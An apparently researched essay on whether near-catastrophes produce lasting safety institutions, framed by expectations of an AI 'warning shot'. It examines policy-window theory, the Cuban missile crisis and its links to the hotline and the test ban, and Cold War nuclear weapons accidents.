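# Do near-catastrophes produce lasting safety institutions, and what does that predict for AI?

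## What counts as a near-catastrophe and as a lasting safety institution?

A near-catastrophe is an event that could plausibly have led to a very large disaster but did not. The best-known cases come from the Cold War. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Other near-catastrophes led to no new safeguards, and governments have since abandoned some of the safeguards they did build. It is therefore an open question how much reform to expect from a near-catastrophe and how long that reform is likely to last.

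Whether near-catastrophes produce lasting safety institutions has become a practical question because many people expect governments to regulate advanced AI seriously only after something frightening happens. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the chief executive of a leading AI company had described a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Gardels) reports what appears to be the same conversation and adds that the executive feared governments would otherwise stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in November 2026 that such a "Chernobyl" would come that year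 or the next. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Hinton meant an attack on energy systems that brings down power grids or the financial system for an extended period, which societies could recover from but world leaders would notice.

In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states shut down a dangerous AI system, recognise the episode as an early sign of worse to come, and agree to restrict the size of new training runs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a scare would not, by itself, ease a race between two developers. In its model, the leader receives a payoff L, the follower receives F, and a disaster reduces both payoffs by the same amount, D. The threshold for rushing ahead is L = F, because D is subtracted from both sides and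 cancels. A scare that raises everyone's estimate of D therefore leaves the pressure to be first unchanged. It can even increase the pressure if each developer trusts itself more than its rival to avoid the disaster. The result depends on the assumption that a disaster harms both sides equally, and the paper allows one exception, for a shock severe enough that governments impose liability rules or the competitors agree to share the winnings. Whether shocks lead to such changes is a historical question.

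### Four kinds of event

Writers on the subject often treat four kinds of event as one, though they differ in who learns of the danger and how long they have to think about it. One kind is a crisis that nearly becomes a war. Governments threaten each other on purpose, leaders on both sides know at the time that they are in danger, and the people who live through it are often the ones who could sign an agreement afterwards.

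In a false alarm, an early-warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Both superpowers built these networks of radars and satellites because a ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. The networks are meant to detect a launch in time for leaders to decide whether to fire back before the warheads land. A false alarm can be over in minutes, and only a few officers may ever hear of it. It is more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet month, because the officers on duty already half expect an attack.

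Some limited disasters also warn of larger ones. People died at Chernobyl and in the COVID-19 pandemic, so both were disasters rather than near misses. They show how governments behave when nobody can dismiss a danger as hypothetical. Reform should be easiest then, so if a disaster on that scale leaves a gap in protection unfilled, a near miss that hurt nobody would probably leave it unfilled too. But the treaties that followed Chernobyl are weak evidence that a near miss at the same reactor would have produced them. Disasters also divert effort from prevention. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the eleven laws that the US Congress passed in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020. The laws paid for economic relief, testing and care, and loosened the rules of existing programmes. None of them aimed to prevent another pandemic, though the study covers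 only the first months of the crisis.

Finally, people sometimes discover a danger without an accident or a particular day on which they narrowly escaped it. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible.

The term "near-catastrophe" overlaps with "near miss" and "warning shot". A near miss is any event in which a safeguard, a person or luck prevented serious harm, and a near-catastrophe is a near miss with very large stakes. Writers on AI use "warning shot" for an event that makes a larger future danger visible while leaving time to act on it. A near-catastrophe may warn almost nobody, as when a false alarm stays secret for thirty years. A disaster such as Chernobyl can also be a warning shot, although it is not a near miss because the harm occurred.

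### Safety institutions and the test of durability

A safety institution is a standing arrangement for preventing or containing disaster. The simplest is a hotline, a dedicated communication link between governments or militaries for crises. A notification duty requires a state or company to tell others about an accident, or about a missile test that they might mistake for an attack. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. It often includes verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping the agreement. Within an industry, a reporting system collects accounts of near misses from the people who saw them, and an inspectorate sends outsiders to examine a site and, where it has legal powers, to order changes.

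These arrangements differ greatly in what they require of the parties. A hotline costs little and constrains nobody, whereas an inspectorate gives outsiders some power over the people who run the plant. Counting the institutions that followed an event would therefore be a poor measure of how much safer anyone became.

A repair does not count as an institution. Replacing a faulty computer chip after a false alarm reduces the danger, but it gives nobody a continuing duty to look for the next fault. A new law may not count either. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after a disaster do little more than send extra money to existing programmes, without any examination of how well those programmes worked.

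An institution is durable if it still performs its function after a change of government and after either a serious worsening of relations between the parties or a loss of public attention. An agreement that has lasted ten calm years under the leaders who signed it has not yet faced this test, and neither has anything that governments or companies set up last summer. A hotline that one side declines to answer in a crisis fails the test, even if it still formally exists. The test is strict on treaties that end for reasons unrelated to safety, but the parties most need a safeguard when relations are bad.

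### Policy windows and focusing events

Most work on how a shock turns into a policy starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three simultaneous streams in a political system. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises them. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they ought to address. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, the strongest of which are well worked out and practicable. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. The streams are largely independent, so officials can worry for years about a problem nobody knows how to solve, while experts refine a solution no politician wants. Occasionally all three meet and a policy window opens, usually for a short time. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who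 have been waiting to push a favoured scheme, often help to open it.

On this account, a near-catastrophe only draws attention to a problem. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, or if the politics are hostile, attention fades and nothing changes. It also follows that the reform may fit the event badly, because governments adopt whatever proposal is already available.

Critics have found weaknesses in the framework, several of which Signé reviews. It is hard to test because a historian can nearly always find, after a success, that the streams had met; later scholars have tried to attach measurable indicators to each stream. Kingdon also concentrated on how issues reach the agenda, but many go no further. One revision therefore separates an "agenda window", in which problem and proposal come together, from a later "decision window", in which politicians adopt or drop the proposal. Two further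 limits matter for near-catastrophes between states. Kingdon studied the US federal government, whereas a treaty needs a favourable moment in at least two countries at once. The framework also covers only the period up to adoption, so it can't be used to predict whether a reform will still be working twenty years later.

Kingdon thought that problems often need an outside push, which he called a focusing event. He applied the term to crises, disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2018) considers this too broad. His narrower definition comes from his earlier work *After Disaster*, which compared the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm falls, or could fall,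 on a definable area or community; and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Near misses can meet this definition, since revealing a possible harm is enough. But many nuclear false alarms do not, because the public heard of them years later or never. The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get or what it will lead to. Birkland found that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. According to Signé, whether an event opens one depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

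The events that DeLeo and colleagues collect vary in their effect on policy. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also draw strong political attention but seldom change policy, because the subject is so divisive that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Research on floods suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for reform and that governments tend to act after several. If that holds for near-catastrophes, one that seemed to change nothing may have contributed to a reform credited to the next.

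The same study tested COVID-19 against Birkland's definition and found that it mostly did not fit. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and US officials knew of it before the public did. It still dominated the agenda. When COVID-19 cases rose by one standard deviation, mentions in the *Congressional Record* rose by almost 70 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for SARS, an earlier coronavirus outbreak, and 32 per cent for avian influenza. Stories in the *New York Times* rose by more than 300 per cent. Together with the relief laws of 2020, these increases suggest that attention is not a reliable sign that prevention will follow.

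### How to tell whether an event caused a reform

A near-catastrophe caused a reform if, without it, the reform would probably not have come when it did or would have taken a different form. Four kinds of evidence bear on this, but none is conclusive alone.

The order of events is the easiest to check. A scare cannot have started a reform that was already under way, and a gap of months is stronger evidence of a link than a gap of ten years. But even a short gap doesn't prove that the scare caused the reform, because many other things happen in the months after any crisis.

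Earlier proposals are more informative but easier to misread. A crisis may still have mattered even if a draft treaty predated it, because on Kingdon's account one would expect such a draft. The draft's progress before the crisis matters more. If negotiators had been stuck for years and then settled within months of the crisis, with no other obvious change in circumstances, the crisis probably broke the deadlock. If they were already converging, it may have done little more than give people a compelling way to explain the agreement.

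The people who created an institution sometimes explained why. Minutes and letters from the time are better evidence of their reasons than speeches or memoirs. A leader trying to persuade a sceptical legislature to approve an agreement has good reason to cite a recent near-catastrophe, and a retired leader may prefer a more dramatic account.

The test that popular accounts most often omit is comparison with similar cases. If one near miss led to a treaty but three similar ones in the same decade led to nothing, something other than the scare must explain the treaty. The comparison should also include reforms that came without a scare. States agreed to the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 before any disaster in either place, so fear is evidently not the only route to an agreement.

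### Three biases in the record

Even if we apply these tests carefully, the recorded cases are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to remember near-catastrophes that changed something. Suppose there were twenty near-catastrophes and five led to lasting reform. If historians wrote about all five but only three of the other fifteen, their readers would find reform in five of eight cases, when the true rate was five in twenty.

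Secrecy has a similar effect, since governments kept many weapons accidents and false alarms classified for decades and presumably still keep some secret. Some of these missing cases may nevertheless have led to repairs or new procedures that were just as secret. A near miss hidden from the public can only test whether insiders learn, not whether public alarm drives reform. Researchers can reduce both biases by using more archives and deliberately searching for near misses that led to no reform.

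The third problem is survivorship, which no archive can correct. If one of the Cold War's crises had ended in a full nuclear exchange, few historians would be left to compare it with the others. Suppose there were ten crises, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in such a war. The chance of getting through all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per crisis, it would be about 90 per cent. Survivors in either case would look back on ten crises and no war, so the clean record alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the crises were. It also makes the safeguards of the time look more reliable than they were, because if a hotline or warning system had failed badly enough, few people would have been left to record the failure.

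## Did the Cuban missile crisis bring about the hotline and the test ban?

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented near-catastrophe of the Cold War, partly because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped his advisers' discussions. It is also the standard example of a scare that led to reform. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Allison (2022) traces the Moscow–Washington hotline, the first limits on nuclear testing, and the later treaties on missiles and the spread of nuclear weapons to the crisis. But the crisis mattered far more to some of these agreements than to others.

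### The crisis of October 1962

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. After American reconnaissance flights photographed the sites, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. During the crisis Kennedy told his brother Robert that he put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Allison thinks historians have since found nothing to suggest those odds were too high.

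Saturday 27 October was the most dangerous day. A Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. In the Atlantic, the US Navy was dropping signalling depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface. The Navy did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The submarine crews were working in extreme heat with failing equipment, according to documents and testimony published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington.

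Vasili Arkhipov, an officer aboard one of these submarines, B-59, described that night to a conference in Moscow in 1997. After the submarine surfaced, an American plane turned on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge, and for a time the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had fired at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive considers this an implicit confirmation of reports that Savitsky could have used his nuclear torpedo, although Arkhipov played down how close Savitsky came to doing so.

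American officials did not know about the torpedo at the time, so what may have been the closest moment to nuclear war cannot have shaped the proposals they made that winter. But they had seen how slowly the two leaders exchanged messages. Letters went through ordinary diplomatic channels, where clerks had to encode, transmit, decode and translate them. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges took seven hours, Allison gives eleven, and Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about twelve to receive and decode. A second, harsher letter arrived the next morning, and Kennedy and his advisers had to guess which of the two expressed Soviet policy.

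The two governments worked around the problem by improvising. Robert Kennedy carried private messages to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, including the terms of the secret deal that ended the confrontation. Khrushchev then announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, as the German broadcaster DW recounts. He later agreed to remove his bombers from Cuba too, and on 20 November President Kennedy announced at *The President's News Conference* (1962) that he was lifting the blockade.

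### From a magazine editor's idea to a teletype line

The idea of a direct line was at least four years old by then. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed it to American officials in 1958, but nothing came of it. That same year, experts from both sides met in Geneva to discuss safeguards against surprise attack and broke off without agreeing on any. Gorkin kept trying, and in 1960 he raised the idea with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, who was then running for president, and both were interested.

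Officials had serious doubts about a hotline. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), written eighteen months before the crisis, judged that a line would help most if a missile or bomber escaped control. A leader could warn the other side, which would probably believe him because nobody would plan to start a war with a single weapon and a warning call. But the CIA analysts expected the line to work badly in a political crisis, when each side has reason to bluff and keep its intentions unclear. Demanding clarification that the other leader did not want to give might make matters worse. The analysts also expected Khrushchev to enjoy the prestige and thought he might call to protest every large American bomber exercise. They expected suspicion from the Chinese government, and from the French president and West German chancellor, who disliked the idea of the superpowers settling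 matters between themselves.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but neither leader brought it up. A crisis over the status of West Berlin revived the State Department's interest that summer, and in 1962 both governments formally proposed better communications between heads of government. Neither proposal was adopted because both were tied to disarmament, according to the State Department's narrative in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The American proposal, made in April, was part of a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet one, made in July, was an amendment to a rival draft. The Soviet government would not separate its communications proposal from the rest of its programme, so a cheap and fairly uncontroversial link could not be set up without an agreement on general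 disarmament.

Kennedy did not seem to be in a hurry either. When a reporter asked him on 23 July 1962 whether he was making progress towards a direct telephone line to Khrushchev, he said that he was not, and that communications were not the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ" (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*).

Three months later he had reason to think otherwise. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the main forum for arms control talks, on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed a direct link between capitals. The crucial change was that governments could adopt the measures one at a time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) records that this surprised officials in Washington,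 who attributed it to the missile crisis. It cites a memoir by Mason Willrich, the official who drafted the American negotiators' instructions. Direct talks opened in Geneva four days after the Soviet announcement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line began working on 30 August 1963, ten months after the crisis.

The hotline was a pair of teletype terminals, machines that print text sent over a wire, not the "red telephone" of films. A cable circuit ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a reserve. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, each country installed its own machines in the other's capital. Messages printed in the sender's language at the Kremlin or the Pentagon, and the recipients translated them. A message took a few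 minutes to arrive. The designers rejected a voice line because they feared hasty answers, outbursts of temper and mistranslation. *Time* reported that Kennedy worried a few heated words might start a war.

The hotline needed no verification because it did not limit anything that either side could keep in secret. Each government agreed to run the link on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. If one had let its terminal fail, the other would have noticed from the routine test messages that operators exchanged. The agreement did not require either government to use the line. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, suspect that this was a compromise, because both governments feared that a readiness to talk might weaken their threats. Inspectors could not have stopped a leader from lying over the hotline, which the CIA's analysts had noted was still possible.

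There is strong evidence that the crisis brought about the hotline. Proposals for a direct line had circulated since 1958 without result. Within two months of the crisis the Americans had separated the idea from general disarmament, and within six the Soviet government had stopped insisting that it be part of a package. In July 1962 Kennedy had denied that communications were the difficulty, but in his speech at American University on 10 June 1963 he argued that a direct line would help to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis. The Berlin crisis of 1961, also a frightening confrontation between the same two leaders, had revived interest in a line but did not produce one. The slow messages of October 1962 exposed the specific problem that a direct line could fix.

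Both governments, however, were already interested in a hotline before the crisis. Khrushchev had liked the idea since 1960, and both sides had formally proposed some version of it before any missile reached Cuba. They might well have built one later in the 1960s without the crisis. Evidence about Soviet motives is also thin, since the explanation for Moscow's acceptance comes from American officials. Part of the appeal may have been status. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that since 1962 governments have come to value such lines more for prestige and less for their usefulness in a crisis. The hotline also left some of that October's dangers in place, because it connected only the two heads of government, and neither could have used it to reach the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59.

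### Fallout and the quarrel over inspections

The test ban has a longer history, which began with fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The most notorious was the American "Bravo" shot of 1954, whose yield of fifteen megatons was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. The US Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that testing harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised concerns about radioactive strontium in food. Burr and Montford also cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

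In May 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that other countries seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a pause in nuclear testing might help. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in 1955, but as part of a disarmament plan that also required closing all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, regard both sides' proposals from this period mostly as propaganda.

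Serious talks began in 1958. In March the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests, which put Eisenhower under pressure to respond. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Based on their report, the United States agreed to stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. Negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the three powers then observed a moratorium for nearly three years.

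The negotiators spent most of that time arguing about inspections. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from an atmospheric test at a distance, but a small underground explosion can look like a minor earthquake on a seismograph. The American negotiators therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. In the early 1960s they usually demanded 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors in Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three, and at times none. Soviet leaders regarded inspection as licensed spying, and the Americans did hope that inspectors would help to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that he also resisted inspections because they would have revealed how weak the Soviet position was.

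Two crises then undid the negotiators' progress. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on a ban that would exclude small underground tests, leaving the leaders to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union, and any chance of a settlement at that month's Paris summit disappeared. In the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by offering a ban on atmospheric tests alone, with no inspections, but Khrushchev turned it down. The United States resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers exploded a record 178 devices.

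Meanwhile the Western governments had concluded that a complete ban was probably out of reach. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which covers declassified papers in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows how the limited treaty took shape. In August 1962 American negotiators were instructed to offer a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water if the Soviet side would not accept inspections. Kennedy and Macmillan announced the offer and published a draft treaty on 27 August, two months before the missile crisis. Negotiators in Moscow adopted that draft the following July with two main changes.

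### What changed between August 1962 and July 1963

Khrushchev could have had nearly the same test ban treaty before the crisis, so the crisis might explain why he accepted it but cannot explain its terms. In the letters that ended the confrontation, Khrushchev said he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger", they could make real progress. Both letters became public the same day, so each man was also addressing the world, which makes the letters weak evidence of what either privately wanted.

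On 19 December Khrushchev gave ground by offering two or three inspections a year. He believed he was accepting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets thought he had suggested two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy was privately willing to go down to six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. Khrushchev would not move any further, and the talks stalled again. He also kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963.

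The order of events therefore gives only modest support to the view that the crisis produced the treaty. Fear of war may have made both leaders keener on an agreement, but seven months after the crisis their negotiators were still deadlocked over inspection, the question that had divided them in 1958.

Khrushchev then accepted an American and British proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow, and the three leaders exchanged secret messages. On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, because it would need no inspections.

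At the envoys' first session, on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. The Americans also noticed that the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were experts on underground tests, were not answering their telephones. Two days later, in *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) was already describing a ban limited to places that did not require on-site inspection. In the remaining bargaining, the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, the Soviet side accepted a right of withdrawal, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July and their governments signed it on 5 August, 21 days after the talks opened. ADST (2016), an organisation that records the memories of American diplomats, attributes the speed of the talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

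Burr and Montford, who edited the declassified record, mention that the crisis increased both sides' interest in a ban, but they give much more space to fallout and to China. Kennedy wanted a treaty largely because he hoped it would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons, and China worried him most. His advisers expected a ban to isolate the Chinese government if it tested anyway, and some considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev ignored hints about joint action, but his own quarrel with China was now bitter. Averell Harriman, the chief American envoy, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to expose China as the one country refusing to cooperate. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow at the same time as Harriman, and Deng was attacking the whole range of Soviet policy.

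The split with China may have made the treaty possible, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the missile crisis. Chinese leaders had publicly accused Khrushchev of capitulating over Cuba, which deepened the split and gave him less reason to avoid offending them. The crisis may therefore have helped bring about the treaty by worsening Soviet relations with China, apart from any fear of nuclear war it caused.

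Public anger over fallout is the strongest reason to think some test ban treaty would have come without the crisis. It had been building since 1954 and would have continued as long as atmospheric testing did. By August 1962 a workable draft existed that required no inspectors. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. But years of public anger had not produced a treaty, and Khrushchev had refused an atmospheric ban in September 1961, when the pressure was already high. The evidence suggests that the crisis brought forward an agreement that was likely sooner or later. Without the crisis, an atmospheric ban seems quite plausible in 1965 or 1966, but less so in the summer of 1963.

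Earlier crises had set the talks back. The U-2 affair embarrassed both leaders and gave neither a reason to make concessions, and the Berlin crisis encouraged displays of strength. The missile crisis was different because Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a war that neither wanted, then ended the crisis by bargaining privately. That experience probably made the secret correspondence of 1963 easier, though this is hard to prove.

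The limited treaty was possible because it left out the hardest problem, underground testing. The *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. Leaving these tests out ended the dispute over inspections and won the support of the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the United States ahead. According to Kimball and Boese, they agreed to the treaty in return for a promise of vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

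The missile crisis almost became a nuclear war, but the test ban treaty dealt mainly with radioactive contamination. It did that well, as the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China continued for some years. But it did nothing to slow decisions in a crisis or to keep nuclear torpedoes off submarines. We would expect this kind of mismatch from Kingdon's account of policy windows, because the proposal that was ready in 1962 had been written for a different problem.

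### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT and the growing arsenals

Allison argues more broadly that the superpowers learned from the crisis to restrain themselves and each other, and that this led to the main arms control agreements. He cites Kennedy's warning at American University against confronting an opponent with "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". He connects the lessons of 1962 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

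The concern that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was older than the crisis. The United Nations General Assembly had called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961, and Rusk had told Dobrynin in August 1962 that both their countries would be better off if nobody else acquired them. In December 1962, after the crisis, Rusk began sounding out Britain, France and West Germany about an agreement not to transfer nuclear weapons to other countries, and the Office of the Historian credits this initiative with eventually producing the treaty. In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly that he feared 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet government feared a West German bomb most, and it objected to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. The crisis did not resolve that disagreement, and when Harriman raised proliferation in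 Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev and Gromyko showed no interest.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took five more years, and by then neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was in office. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, which gave both superpowers a new reason to act. The crisis may have strengthened Kennedy's interest in non-proliferation, but it is hard to argue that there would have been no treaty without it. The same is largely true of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which people sometimes also credit to the crisis. Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, had announced in September 1962, the month before the crisis, that the United States meant to keep the arms race out of space.

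The link to SALT is weaker still, because the talks did not begin until 1969. By then the Soviet Union had built up its missile forces to near equality with the United States, and the crisis may have encouraged the buildup. According to a widely repeated story, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator soon after the crisis that his country would never let itself be caught in such a position again. If Soviet leaders drew that lesson, the crisis contributed to SALT partly by speeding up the arms race that the talks were supposed to limit.

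Both arsenals kept growing after 1963. Declassified US figures show the American stockpile rising from about 25,000 warheads in 1962 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at a little over 3,000 in 1962 and around 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Warhead totals are a crude measure of danger, and the 1963 agreements did not promise to reduce them. Still, this growth makes it unlikely that the two governments learned general restraint from the crisis.

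The first agreements may even have made the next ones seem less urgent. Kimball and Boese argue that the test ban ended the most visible part of the arms race and so reduced public pressure for a complete ban and for arms control generally. Miller quotes Schelling, who had helped to think of the hotline, writing in 1984 that he had hoped for a series of further measures to calm crises, but that the hotline "certainly did not initiate" one.

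Other governments took different lessons from the same events. The CWIHP Bulletin, a journal of documents from Cold War archives, warns that the crisis is probably the most misused analogy in American foreign policy, and that people invoked it to support both the gradual escalation of the war in Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hardliners in Hanoi concluded from Khrushchev's retreat that the Soviet Union was weak and decided to step up the war in South Vietnam.

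## What came of the Cold War's weapons accidents, false alarms and 1983 war scare?

The Cuban missile crisis lasted nearly two weeks and frightened the two leaders who could sign an agreement afterwards. Most of the Cold War's other near-catastrophes ended within minutes or hours, and few people knew at the time how serious they were. Bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, warships collided, and computers gave false warnings of attack. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer may have led some Soviet commanders to fear a real attack. Washington and Moscow signed agreements in the years around these events, but the most dangerous events rarely led to them.

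### Hydrogen bombs in Spain and Greenland

From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. It sometimes had twelve in the air at once, and during the Cuban missile crisis it flew as many as 75 armed missions a day. Bombers sometimes crash, so these flights made it likely that some would crash with live weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) lists 25 Air Force accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968.

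On 17 January 1966 a B-52 struck its refuelling tanker over Spain and broke up. Three of its four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium leaked from the damaged bombs, and more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup. The Navy took eleven weeks to recover the missing bomb. The search was too large to hide, and the Americans eventually taped over the bomb's serial number and showed it to Spanish officials and press photographers.

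Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on a B-52 near Thule air base in Greenland because the crew had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. Six of the seven men survived by bailing out. The aircraft hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its four bombs went off, scattering radioactive debris but causing no nuclear explosion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

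Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Within hours the Danish prime minister declared that no aircraft carrying them could be flying over Greenland. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) found that SAC had been sending at least two armed flights a day over the island for most of a decade. Denmark was less than 48 hours from a national election, and the American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been diverted to Thule in an emergency. This became the official story, although the bomber's assigned mission was to circle above the base. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) show that, after four months of negotiation, the two governments secretly reaffirmed that Greenland would be free of nuclear weapons "in peacetime" but allowed them in a defence emergency.

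The day after the crash, SAC ordered the weapons off its airborne bombers. Later monitoring flights carried none and avoided Greenland. But SAC had already cut the programme to four aircraft by the time of Palomares. Better early warning and a growing force of land-based Minuteman missiles meant that the United States no longer depended on bombers to survive a first strike.

Earlier crashes had not stopped the flights. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two bombs on board. A laboratory report that the Archive published in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) says the force of the crash set off mechanical actions inside both bombs, even though they were in the "safe" position. The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure and continued the flights. Goldsboro probably came closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule did, but in 1961 SAC still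 considered the flights essential. By 1968 it could give them up with little loss, and an ally was demanding an explanation.

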